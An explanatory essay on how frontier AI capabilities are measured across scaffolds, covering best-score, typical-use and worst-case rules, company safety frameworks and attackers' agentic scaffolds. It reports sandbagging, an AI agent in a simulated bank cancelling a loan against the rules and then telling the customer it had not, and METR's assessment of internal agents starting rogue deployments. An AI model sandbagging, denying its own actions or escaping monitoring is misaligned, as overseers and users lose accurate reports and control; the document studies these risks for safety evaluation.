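Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use, and it commits to watching for new techniques and reassessing. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, which is known as sandbagging, OpenAI would either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or use a conservative upper bound on what the model could score.

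On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the lower-bound rule and discloses that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

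In the same document, OpenAI says that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them does not establish that a model has it. This seems to reverse the argument from success and failure by making failure the informative result, but it follows from most tests being proxies. A model that solves a hacking exercise has proved that it can solve the exercise, which may be much easier than attacking a well-defended company. If it can't solve even the exercise, it probably can't carry out the attack. That inference works only if the failure is real and not a false negative from a weak scaffold, so good elicitation is needed both to find successes and to make failures believable.

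On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Critical is the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's framework and calls for safeguards even during development. After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet that level. It explained that Astra, "with the right tools and access", could discover previously unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. The finding is about what Astra can do when well equipped, so a poor result in a plain scaffold would not contradict it. The framework's wording on scaffolds may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI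 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Google's commitment is looser. In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 April 2026, Google says it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". (Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task.) It aims to assess the systems that people will likely build with the model, given the threat under study. "Appropriate" leaves more to judgement than "best presently-available", and a likely system may be weaker than the best one.

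Google concedes that other actors may put much more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google does. There it may also judge a model by how much the model speeds up Google's own work. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level, in case that would happen between full assessments. This is a sensible way to use a lower bound, provided the margin between the threshold and the critical level is at least as large as the part of the elicitation gap that others could close before the next assessment.

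### What companies disclosed in 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for one model each. It used the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as the standard. Three of the eight companies had reported something.

| Company and model | Scaffolds and tools | Repeated attempts and computing budget | Other methods |
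|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Context resets and automatic summaries in a cybersecurity test; tools in biology and cybersecurity | Flexible token limits; five attempts in a virology test | Prompts revised after studying failures; a version without safety refusals |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tools in cybersecurity; scaffolds "where relevant" | Twelve attempts at hacking exercises | A version without safety refusals; custom prompts |
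| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds in tests of cybersecurity, AI research and deception | 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity | Prompt engineering in weapons-related and cybersecurity tests |

The institute entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Those companies may have done elicitation work without publishing it, but outsiders could not tell whether a low score came from the model or from a poor setup. OpenAI's entry was also incomplete, because its system card did not specify which tests had used scaffolds, custom prompts or the version without refusals. The comparison describes practice in 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of those in it.

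"Best score" needs a definition because it depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success is 46% with twelve attempts (1 − 0.95¹²) and 92% with fifty. Two companies could therefore report 46% and 92% for the same model in the same scaffold. The higher figure is reasonable if an attacker can make fifty attempts and tell which one worked, as is often possible when breaking into a computer. It is less reasonable for a laboratory protocol if each check takes weeks of bench work.

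Even the fuller entries list techniques without giving the hours that engineers spent on tuning or the number of setups they tried and dropped. Google's entry, for example, includes 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours on AI research tasks. Each set totals about 32 hours, so Google was comparing two ways to divide the same running time.

### When a best score measures the evaluator's effort

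The main objection to judging a model at its best known score is that the score depends partly on how hard someone looked for it, and evaluators do not look equally hard for every model. As Starace points out, when two teams each test a different model in its best scaffold, the quality of the scaffolds confounds the comparison.

METR's time horizons are a prominent case. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original paper on the measure, and did lighter work on the others. Some of the difference between those two and the rest might therefore come from the extra tuning. METR acknowledged that proper elicitation can make a very large difference, and treated its published figures as reasonable lower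 bounds.

AISI describes current elicitation methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks", so a scaffold that took three weeks to tune for one model may be close to untuned for another.

The table below gives an invented example. Evaluators tune a scaffold for Model D for four weeks and for Model E for two, and record the best score so far at the end of each week.

| Weeks of tuning | Model D | Model E |
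|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 39 |
| 2 | 53 | 48 |
| 3 | 57 | not tried |
| 4 | 58 | not tried |

D's best score is ten points higher than E's, but after two weeks of tuning each, the difference was only five. Suppose the threshold is 60. D is closer to it, but its last week of tuning added only one point, so it may be near its limit. E's last week added nine, so the conclusion that E is below the threshold is less well supported. Someone who reads only the final scores would probably worry about D instead.

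The objection weakens rankings more than it weakens verdicts that a model has crossed a threshold. If D had reached 62, it would have crossed the threshold, however little work anyone had done on E. Unequal effort matters when a model stays below the threshold. A rule that uses the best known score, regardless of how it was found, gives developers a reason to stop early, because a lower score lets them avoid the cost of extra safeguards.

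### Making the effort comparable

One reply is to give every model the same tuning budget. This would remove the crudest unfairness in the table, but evaluators would have to choose whether to equalise engineers' time, the number of setups, tokens or attempts. Even after the same amount of work, one model can be further from its best performance than another.

Starace's experiment shows how that can happen even without tuning. He ran five models in the same three scaffolds. In the two more elaborate scaffolds, about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's runs on the harder questions failed to finish, almost entirely because of a software defect that did not affect the Google and OpenAI models. Opus's best scaffold beat its worst by 14 points when he counted those runs as failures and by 28 when he excluded them. Treating all five models alike therefore understated what Opus could do. Starace also switched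 off the models' extended reasoning to control costs, which kept the comparison even but probably held some scores below their best.

Under the Network's guidance, scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. A fair search for best scores can therefore use different scaffolds for different models, as long as the tasks and scoring stay the same.

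A stopping rule fixed in advance can aim for equal thoroughness instead of equal hours, as the one in METR's 2024 guidelines does. Evaluators keep working on the development tasks until they have dealt with every spurious failure, such as a bug or a premature time limit. They must also have addressed either all the major types of failure, or the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. They then move to the test tasks, where they may still fix spurious failures but not real ones. The time needed under this rule might vary from three days for one model to three weeks for another.

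When METR proposed this rule, it had not yet run a full evaluation that way. METR suggested that a third party confirm that evaluators had followed the rule by reading the test transcripts and checking the explanation for every failure. It also warned that if excluding or repeating runs makes the final score significantly lower, the evaluators may be gaming the test.

A rule that judges a model at its best known score also has to cover the computing budget. AISI found that raising the usual caps on agents' compute changes their measured capability and how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance. The best score under a tight cap may therefore understate what the model can do with more compute. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens.

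Publishing the effort spent and the attempts that failed would let readers adjust for them when interpreting a score, which no rule can do for them. The Network tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final one. For Models D and E, the weekly scores would be enough to show that E was still improving when work stopped. Starace published his plan before collecting data and then listed his departures from it, including the change to reasoning, a different set of tools in one scaffold and the completion of only 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs. Readers can therefore see those choices and disagree with them.

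Evaluators of dangerous capabilities cannot publish everything, since a detailed account of what finally worked could help someone misuse the model. OpenAI reserves the right to redact its disclosures for safety or to protect intellectual property. But publishing the number of setups, the hours of work and the rise in the score over time would reveal very little about the prompts.

METR also wants evaluators to state that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the model's performance, and that they don't expect another team to beat their score by much. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat it. If that team raises E from 48 to 58, the first team's statement was wrong, and a ten-point margin would barely have covered the difference.

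## The case for judging a model under typical conditions

A model's best known score depends on how hard someone searched for it, and it may come from a scaffold that almost nobody runs. Judging a model under typical conditions avoids both problems, but "typical" can mean running every model in one standard scaffold or running each model in the scaffold that most of its users have.

A model's score in a standard scaffold can differ from its score in the scaffolds people use. In the invented trial, Model A scores 40% in the shared loop and Model B scores 48%. Suppose most of A's users run it in the commercial harness, where it scores 62%, and most of B's users run it in the security scaffold, where it scores 60%. The ranking then reverses, and both models exceed a 55% threshold that they stay below in the shared loop. A rule that refers to typical conditions therefore has to specify either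 the standard scaffold or the scaffolds people use.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats a good fit between model and scaffold as signal when choosing a complete system, but as error when ranking the models themselves. On the public leaderboards it studied, system rankings had a reliability of at least 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the reliability of model rankings was as low as 0.15.

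### Comparing models in one scaffold

The argument for a standard scaffold is that it rules out differences between scaffolds as an explanation for differences in scores. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, note that a comparison of models is valid when the scaffold is fixed, and that otherwise it mixes the effects of model and scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5's score differed by 9.5 points between that scaffold and Claude Code, which is more than the range across all six models. If one developer had reported its score from its own product and the other five from the standard scaffold, readers could easily have mistaken a better scaffold for a better model.

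A regulator who wants to know how fast a dangerous capability is growing also needs to test last year's model and this year's under the same conditions. Otherwise, progress in scaffolds will look like progress in models. A standard scaffold also takes little work to use, because nobody has to tune it for each new model. If a model scores fifteen points higher than its predecessor in an unchanged scaffold, that is a good reason to start the laborious search for its best score.

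### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Such comparisons used to be rare. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier results on the nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of their models in the same scaffold. Their list of earlier evaluations suggests that these two were GAIA and SWE-bench Verified. GAIA had dozens of entries, but most came from scaffolds used with only one or two of the models.

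Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard varies the model, the scaffold and the benchmark. They call the software behind it a harness, but it runs scaffolds and isn't one itself. It accepts any scaffold that provides one Python function for taking in tasks and returning answers. It can give each task its own virtual machine, run hundreds of them in parallel, log every call to the model and add up the cost. The software cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

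The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of them ran at two levels of reasoning effort. The table lists the benchmarks, the scaffolds in the main analysis, and the average cost of running one model through one benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Scaffolds | Average cost |
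|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Operates live websites | 300 | Browser-Use, SeeAct | $452 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web search and reasoning | 165 | Open Deep Research | $368 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs software bugs | 50 | SWE-Agent, generalist | $326 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | Tool Calling | $203 |
| AssistantBench | Does slow, multi-step web research | 33 | Browser-Use | $120 |
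| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of scientific papers | 45 | CORE-Agent, generalist | $109 |
| USACO | Solves competitive programming problems | 307 | Episodic + Semantic | $79 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customer service | 50 | Generalist | $49 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses and plots data | 102 | Self-Debug | $13 |

Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts at tasks, for about $40,000. Because of cost, they ran most combinations only once, so they could not measure run-to-run variation, and they used Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, where Opus would have cost an estimated $20,000. They also left out cybersecurity, which was hard to integrate, so the leaderboard shows how to compare models fairly but does not test any dangerous capability. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site now lists 26,597 attempts. The team has stopped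 adding new models while it works on measuring agents' reliability.

The "generalist" in the table is the team's own all-purpose scaffold, which has web search, a command line, a file editor and a planning step after every four actions. Specialised scaffolds beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Using the same scaffold for every task therefore tends to produce scores that are comparable but low, and low scores matter more when testing whether a model reaches a threshold than when ranking models.

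Conditions also changed when nobody had altered the scaffold. The hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so results from before and after the switch describe different models. OpenAI released two new models without a setting that many scaffolds relied on, and developers had to rewrite those scaffolds before they could run the models. A defect in a standard scaffold also affects every model tested with it. The official few-shot scaffold for TAU-bench included worked examples from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this after spending about $1,000 on runs, and threw out all the results from that scaffold.

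### Accidents happen in the software people run

The argument for testing the scaffold in use starts from a different kind of harm. A misuse actor picks a scaffold to suit a plan. When an agent deletes the wrong database or conceals a mistake, nobody has picked anything, and the harm arises in whatever software happens to be running. The expected number of accidents is therefore a sum over all use:

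expected accidents = sum over scaffolds of (tasks run in the scaffold × accident rate in that scaffold)

Suppose an agent's main product handles ten million tasks a month and causes an accident in one of every 10,000. An experimental scaffold for the same agent handles a thousand tasks a month and causes an accident in one of every 100. The product then causes 1,000 accidents a month and the experimental scaffold causes 10. An evaluator who looked only for the highest rate would study the experimental scaffold and miss the source of most accidents. Weighting by use also makes the average accident rate meaningful, because an unweighted average depends on which scaffolds someone happened to choose.

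Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, measured how much the scaffold affects one kind of accident, in which a bank's assistant breaks the bank's rules. Four models each handled 156 cases in five scaffolds, in a simulated bank with a 40-section manual. A case counted as correct if the agent did nothing forbidden and refused nothing that the manual required. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, got 93.6% right when a second copy of itself reviewed each action, and 82.1% when it had to search for the rules instead of having the manual in its prompt. It was the best of the four models in the first scaffold and the worst in the second. The scaffold made no detectable difference for another model. The test for interaction fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so the evidence that the scaffold's effect differs by model is only suggestive. Huyut concludes that banks should validate the model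 and scaffold together.

In 26% of the violations, the agent took an action and then told the customer that it had not. In a typical case, it cancelled a loan after the 14-day limit and then explained that the limit had passed. A bank that read only the transcripts, and not the logs, would have recorded a correct refusal. The scripted customer may have invited these false denials by asking for an exception.

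Testing in a standard scaffold can overstate or understate this kind of risk. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) compared a shared scaffold, OpenClaw, with two developers' own products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Agents finished more tasks in both products than in OpenClaw, but they behaved more safely in Claude Code and less safely in Codex, where GPT-5.4 took many more actions.

The number of tasks is only a rough guide to the stakes, because a few agents with access to valuable systems can do more damage than millions of chatbots. AI developers' internal agents are the clearest case. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information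 about how they used and monitored them. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

Opportunity depends on a company's monitoring and security, which a test in a standard loop leaves out, so METR assessed each company's whole arrangement instead of a single model. The companies could redact information and withdraw without anyone announcing it, so METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

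### The cost of false alarms

If a rule requires a developer to act on a result from any scaffold, the developer will sometimes have to act on one from a setup that nobody uses. It may then delay a useful model or restrict what customers can do, and its safety staff may spend weeks on a problem that exists only in the test. If this happens often, people will start to discount the alarms. False alarms become more likely as more scaffolds are tested. If each of twenty unused scaffolds had an independent 5% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

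*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how a scaffold can produce such a result. Six models answered questions about bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), first directly and then in three scaffolds. In two scaffolds, the average safety score stayed within two points of the direct score. In the third, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model and combines their replies, the average fell by 7.3 points. The splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. In a separate comparison, changing only the format and scoring of questions moved some safety scores by 5 to 20 points.

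Some of the 7.3-point fall may therefore reflect damaged questions. The result counts if a product splits questions this way, because its users get those answers, but if none does, tightening safeguards because of the lower score would be a mistake. Gringras likewise concludes that developers need to test each configuration. Models also differed widely around the average. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

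Cost helps predict which setups people will adopt. Vats and Golev found that coding scaffolds differed by up to 40 times in tokens per solved task, while the same model's success rate differed by at most eight points. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching scaffolds could sometimes make the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. Few customers will pay 40 times as much for a few extra points, so an accident that occurs only in the expensive scaffold will be rare. This reasoning applies only to accidents, because an attacker may be willing to pay for the extra points.

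### When one scaffold favours one family of models

Running every model in the same scaffold is unfair if that scaffold suits one developer's models. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 32.0% in Browser-Use, a scaffold for automating a web browser. In SeeAct, which works from screenshots, GPT-5 scored 42.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7%. Kapoor and colleagues report that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's with SeeAct, although GPT-4.1 was an exception. Each model attempted the 300 tasks only once in each scaffold, so GPT-5's lead in SeeAct is about 1.4 standard errors and could be chance. The evidence for an interaction is stronger, because the gap between the models changed by 13.6 points from one scaffold to the other, or about 2.4 standard errors.

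*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found a similar dependence on the scaffold in its small customer-service experiment. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another, and came last in a third.

The remedy is to use several standard scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues derive how much this helps. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is

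reliability = model variance ÷ (model variance + interaction variance ÷ number of scaffolds)

Model variance measures how far the models differ on average, and interaction variance measures how far those differences shift between scaffolds. If the two are equal, the reliability is 0.50 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.80 with four. Adding tasks cannot raise it above these levels. These figures hold only if the scaffolds are a fair sample of those the evaluator cares about, so four scaffolds from the same developer would help much less.

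Testing models with several scaffolds makes a ranking fairer, but averaging the scores can hide a high score with one scaffold. An evaluator who uses standard scaffolds to follow trends still needs a separate test of whether a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold.

### Misuse and the limits of typical use

Typical use reveals little about someone determined to do harm. If 99% of a model's users run it in a coding product that blocks attacks on other people's computers, an attacker will be among the other 1%. Weighting scaffolds by how much they are used would give the attacker's scaffold almost no weight, although it is the one that matters for misuse. A reasonable response is to judge accidents and misaligned behaviour under typical conditions, and misuse under other conditions.

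Agents that started a rogue deployment might run in a scaffold they had chosen or written themselves, so the developer's usual scaffold would no longer limit what they could do. A test in the usual scaffold can show whether agents try to get out of it and whether monitoring catches them, but an evaluator needs something closer to a best known score to estimate what they could do afterwards.

### When to repeat the test

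A test of typical use goes out of date when the typical setup changes, sometimes within months. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found three entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, from different dates, that paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with EPAM's scaffold. They solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. This was the largest change among the five model-scaffold pairs with repeat entries, and the median change was 27 tasks.

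*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents took more unsafe actions when given harmless "skills", which are reusable instructions that an agent loads when they seem relevant to a request. Skills that matched the request had a larger effect than random ones from the same collection, so testing an agent with a random handful of skills would probably understate the effect.

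Developers should repeat the test before they change the model or its reasoning settings, and before they give the agent new tools, permissions, memory or skills. They should also repeat it before changing how the agent finds its instructions or who checks its actions, since those two changes separated qwen's best result from its worst in Huyut's bank. A new test is also needed when use shifts. If the tested scaffold's share of use falls from 80% to 50%, the old result describes only half of current use. Some changes will go unnoticed, as Together AI's replacement of R1 might have, so it is sensible to test on a fixed schedule as well. METR designed its assessment of internal agents to recur periodically, whether or not a company has released a new model, and tentatively planned the next one for late 2026.

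A quick recheck may use too few cases to detect a drop in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85% correct, an evaluator needs about 680 cases per version if each version is tested on different cases. That is more than four times as many as Huyut ran in each scaffold. Testing both versions on the same cases usually reduces the number needed, because cases that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other.

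A standard scaffold has to stay the same for years to be useful, but it can become obsolete in that time. On CORE-Bench Hard, Princeton's team found that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in an updated scaffold built on Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, and declared the benchmark solved. Scores from CORE-Agent no longer reflected what current models could do. When evaluators replace a scaffold, they can run several older models in both versions to link the old scores to the new ones.

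## The case for judging a model by the worst case

Someone who wants to use a model for harm can use a different scaffold from the one evaluators tested or the one most customers run. They can try several, choose the best, and keep improving it after the developer releases the model. A worst-case rule therefore has to cover scaffolds that nobody has tested.

In the invented trial, Model A's best known score is 62%, from the commercial harness. Suppose the threshold for stronger safeguards is 65%, and an attacker later builds a fifth scaffold in which A solves 71% of the tasks. The evaluators would have reported the best known score correctly, but releasing A without stronger safeguards would still have been a mistake. Judging by the worst case means allowing in advance for scaffolds that outperform the known ones.

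### Why a test score needs a margin

Attackers have more time than evaluators. A test may last a few weeks, but customers may use the model for a year or more while other people publish new scaffolds that work with it. If a much better scaffold needs only the access every customer has, many users will suddenly have capabilities that nobody tested.

What the developer can do about this depends on how it released the model. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can close accounts, add filters or withdraw the model, but once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies people have downloaded. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) warns in a footnote that a model with released weights might never pass the company's tests of resistance to misuse, because fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to remove.

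Every test score is thus a lower bound on what an attacker might achieve, and a cautious evaluator adds a margin before comparing it with the threshold:

clear the model only if best known score + margin < threshold

Models D and E scored 58 and 48 after unequal tuning. If the threshold is 60 and evaluators add a margin of ten points to each score, D reaches 68 and needs stronger safeguards, while E reaches 58 and passes. But E was still improving quickly when evaluators stopped working on it, and a sensible margin is wider for a model they have searched less thoroughly.

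The right margin also depends on how strongly a model interacts with its scaffold. If evaluators had never run Model A in the commercial harness, its best known score would have been 50, and they would have needed a 12-point margin to account for the harness. Leaving out Model C's best scaffold would have lowered its best score by only four points.

### Buffers in computing power and time

A margin in percentage points is hard to justify because nobody knows how many points a year of progress will add on a particular test. Developers have more often expressed the margin as a buffer of computing power or time. They choose a test result that a model should reach some distance before the threshold, and prepare safeguards once a model reaches it. Gekker and colleagues likewise recommend testing at the critical level and within a margin of it, so that evaluators can follow a model's progress.

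Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute". A model has six times the effective compute of another if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the other would have with six times the training compute, whether the gain came from more computing power or better algorithms. If effective compute grows fourfold between tests, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything else, including better scaffolds.

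Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, along with a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. But the two problems compound, because a buffer measured from a score that is too low leaves less margin than intended.

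A buffer in computing power also assumes that capability rises fairly smoothly as training grows. A new scaffold can suddenly raise a model's score without further training, so a developer needs a second rule that responds to improvements in elicitation.

### Anthropic's policy in 2025 and 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, required a full assessment of a model if its effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one, or if six months' worth of new elicitation methods had accumulated. Those methods included better prompting and agent scaffolding, so Anthropic would retest an unchanged model because the software around it had improved. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure how much the new methods added.

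In the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". That took four steps:

1. Identify the most likely and consequential threats, including who might act, how, and which missing capability holds them back.
2. Run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a low score doesn't come from a flaw in the test.
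3. Show that researchers cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. They had to assume that someone might steal the weights or get past the safety training, so they tested versions without it. They also had to consider scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.
4. Forecast informally whether further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full assessment.

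"Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without needing large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic also included a safety margin in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products in the months after testing. It conceded that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It expected this might happen well before a model was demonstrably close to it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe, as a worst-case rule requires.

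Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, states that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports that set out the evidence and the arguments based on it.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
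|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic judges capability | Four stated criteria for showing that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold | A reasoned case in a Risk Report, with evaluations and other evidence |
| Elicitation | Enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers, on versions without safety training | No separate standard in the rules for Risk Reports |
| Later gains | Headroom for theft or modification, and informal forecasts | Plans for continued monitoring |
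| Timing | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of new methods | A report every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable public models |
| More capable biological or chemical attacker | A moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |

Version 3.4 is less specific about the tests but somewhat more specific about the attacker. Anthropic may still elicit its models as thoroughly as before, but outsiders can no longer check this against a published standard for elicitation, so they have to wait for each report and judge its argument. Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

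Outside reviewers could fill part of this gap. Anthropic says it will choose reviewers who know how capability tests can mislead, and that they will comment publicly on the analysis. But the policy makes a full external review automatic only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request other reviews.

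Anthropic said it abandoned prespecified tests in 2024 because they may miss emerging risks or set off alarms too early, and because its most accurate tests changed often. These are fair reasons not to fix the tests in advance, but they apply much less to the assumed attacker and level of effort. Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to agree on thresholds while designing a test, so that nobody argues about them once the results are in. A developer could likewise specify the assumed attacker in advance and still replace its tests as often as necessary.

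### What twelve companies had promised

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company justified that its elicitation was comprehensive enough to match what threat actors could do. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored 0%. Anthropic and Microsoft recognised the need to match realistic attackers and listed methods, but gave no figures for the effort involved.

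The companies scored lower on accounting for changes over time. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less for explaining how later fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar enhancements affect their assessments, and none scored above 50%. Ten scored 10% or less for tracking outside factors such as attackers' abilities or the falling cost of elicitation. A company that doesn't track these changes has little basis for deciding how large a margin to use.

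The scores measure companies' written commitments at the time, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's practice may be better or worse than its policy. Anthropic's scores also predate the 2026 rewrite. For example, Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it would test because it combined a fixed interval with a limit on compute growth, but version 3.4 has no such compute trigger.

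### The scaffolds that attackers have used

A margin should reflect what attackers can build. Companies that ban attackers have published some evidence of this, but it covers only the attackers they caught. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers shifting from using AI for productivity to deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations. The next edition (2026) reported that, in the last quarter of 2025, AI mostly made attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving victims and developing malware. Google has since described attackers moving toward agents and autonomous attack frameworks.

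*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Some 80% had misused Claude Code, a scaffold that anyone could buy, so the attackers in this group often used the same product as typical users. They mostly used the model to prepare attacks, and only 54 of them used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

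Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored 100, although it had used 30 attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built a scaffold that connected Claude Code to open-source security tools, so that the model could carry out one stage of an attack after another. Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding of this kind to become the main difference between high-risk attackers and the rest.

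Other groups soon built comparable systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Who | What kind of system |
|---|---|
| A group whose methods fit Russian state espionage | Automated workflows for much of each operation, with people stepping in mainly to revise the instructions |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | A lead agent that divided work among many others, with memory that lasted between sessions and some work running unattended |
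| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | Separate tools and workflows for each affiliate; in one large theft, agents did nearly all the work |
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | A framework for managing several agents, whose jobs included checking findings from different AI models |

A test that uses one agent with no memory between sessions would therefore give the model a simpler scaffold than one already built by a group that included two undergraduates. An attacker's expertise is also an unreliable guide to the danger. In Guru and colleagues' data, technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the other components of the risk score (r = 0.28).

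Anthropic adds that anyone can download public attack frameworks that reproduce much of this scaffolding. Companies can also lose control of their commercial scaffolds, as Anthropic did when it accidentally leaked the code for Claude Code's scaffold in March 2026. Attackers could already use Claude Code as customers, so the leak mattered mainly because it let them study the scaffold, alter it or adapt it to another model.

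These reports do not establish how large a margin should be. Nobody has published a comparison of the attackers' scaffolds with the evaluators' best ones on the same tasks, so the attackers' scaffolds may be more elaborate but no stronger. The cyber operations in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no such activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's customers, although the company argued in its August 2025 misuse report that its cases probably reflect patterns across all frontier models.

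### An unlimited worst case fails every model

If evaluators must allow for any scaffold that someone might build, no model can pass. A scaffold could contain a finished attack program and require the model only to answer "yes" to start it. Every model that can do this would score 100%, including models that nobody considers dangerous. Developers would then have no reason to prefer one model over another, and no way to decide which models need expensive safeguards first.

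Part of the answer is to count only what the model adds. The finished program would work just as well without a model, so the model contributes nothing to the attack. Anthropic applies this idea to novel biological and chemical weapons in version 3.4, where it asks whether a model could replace scarce experts a team would otherwise have to recruit. It suggests comparing this with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023.

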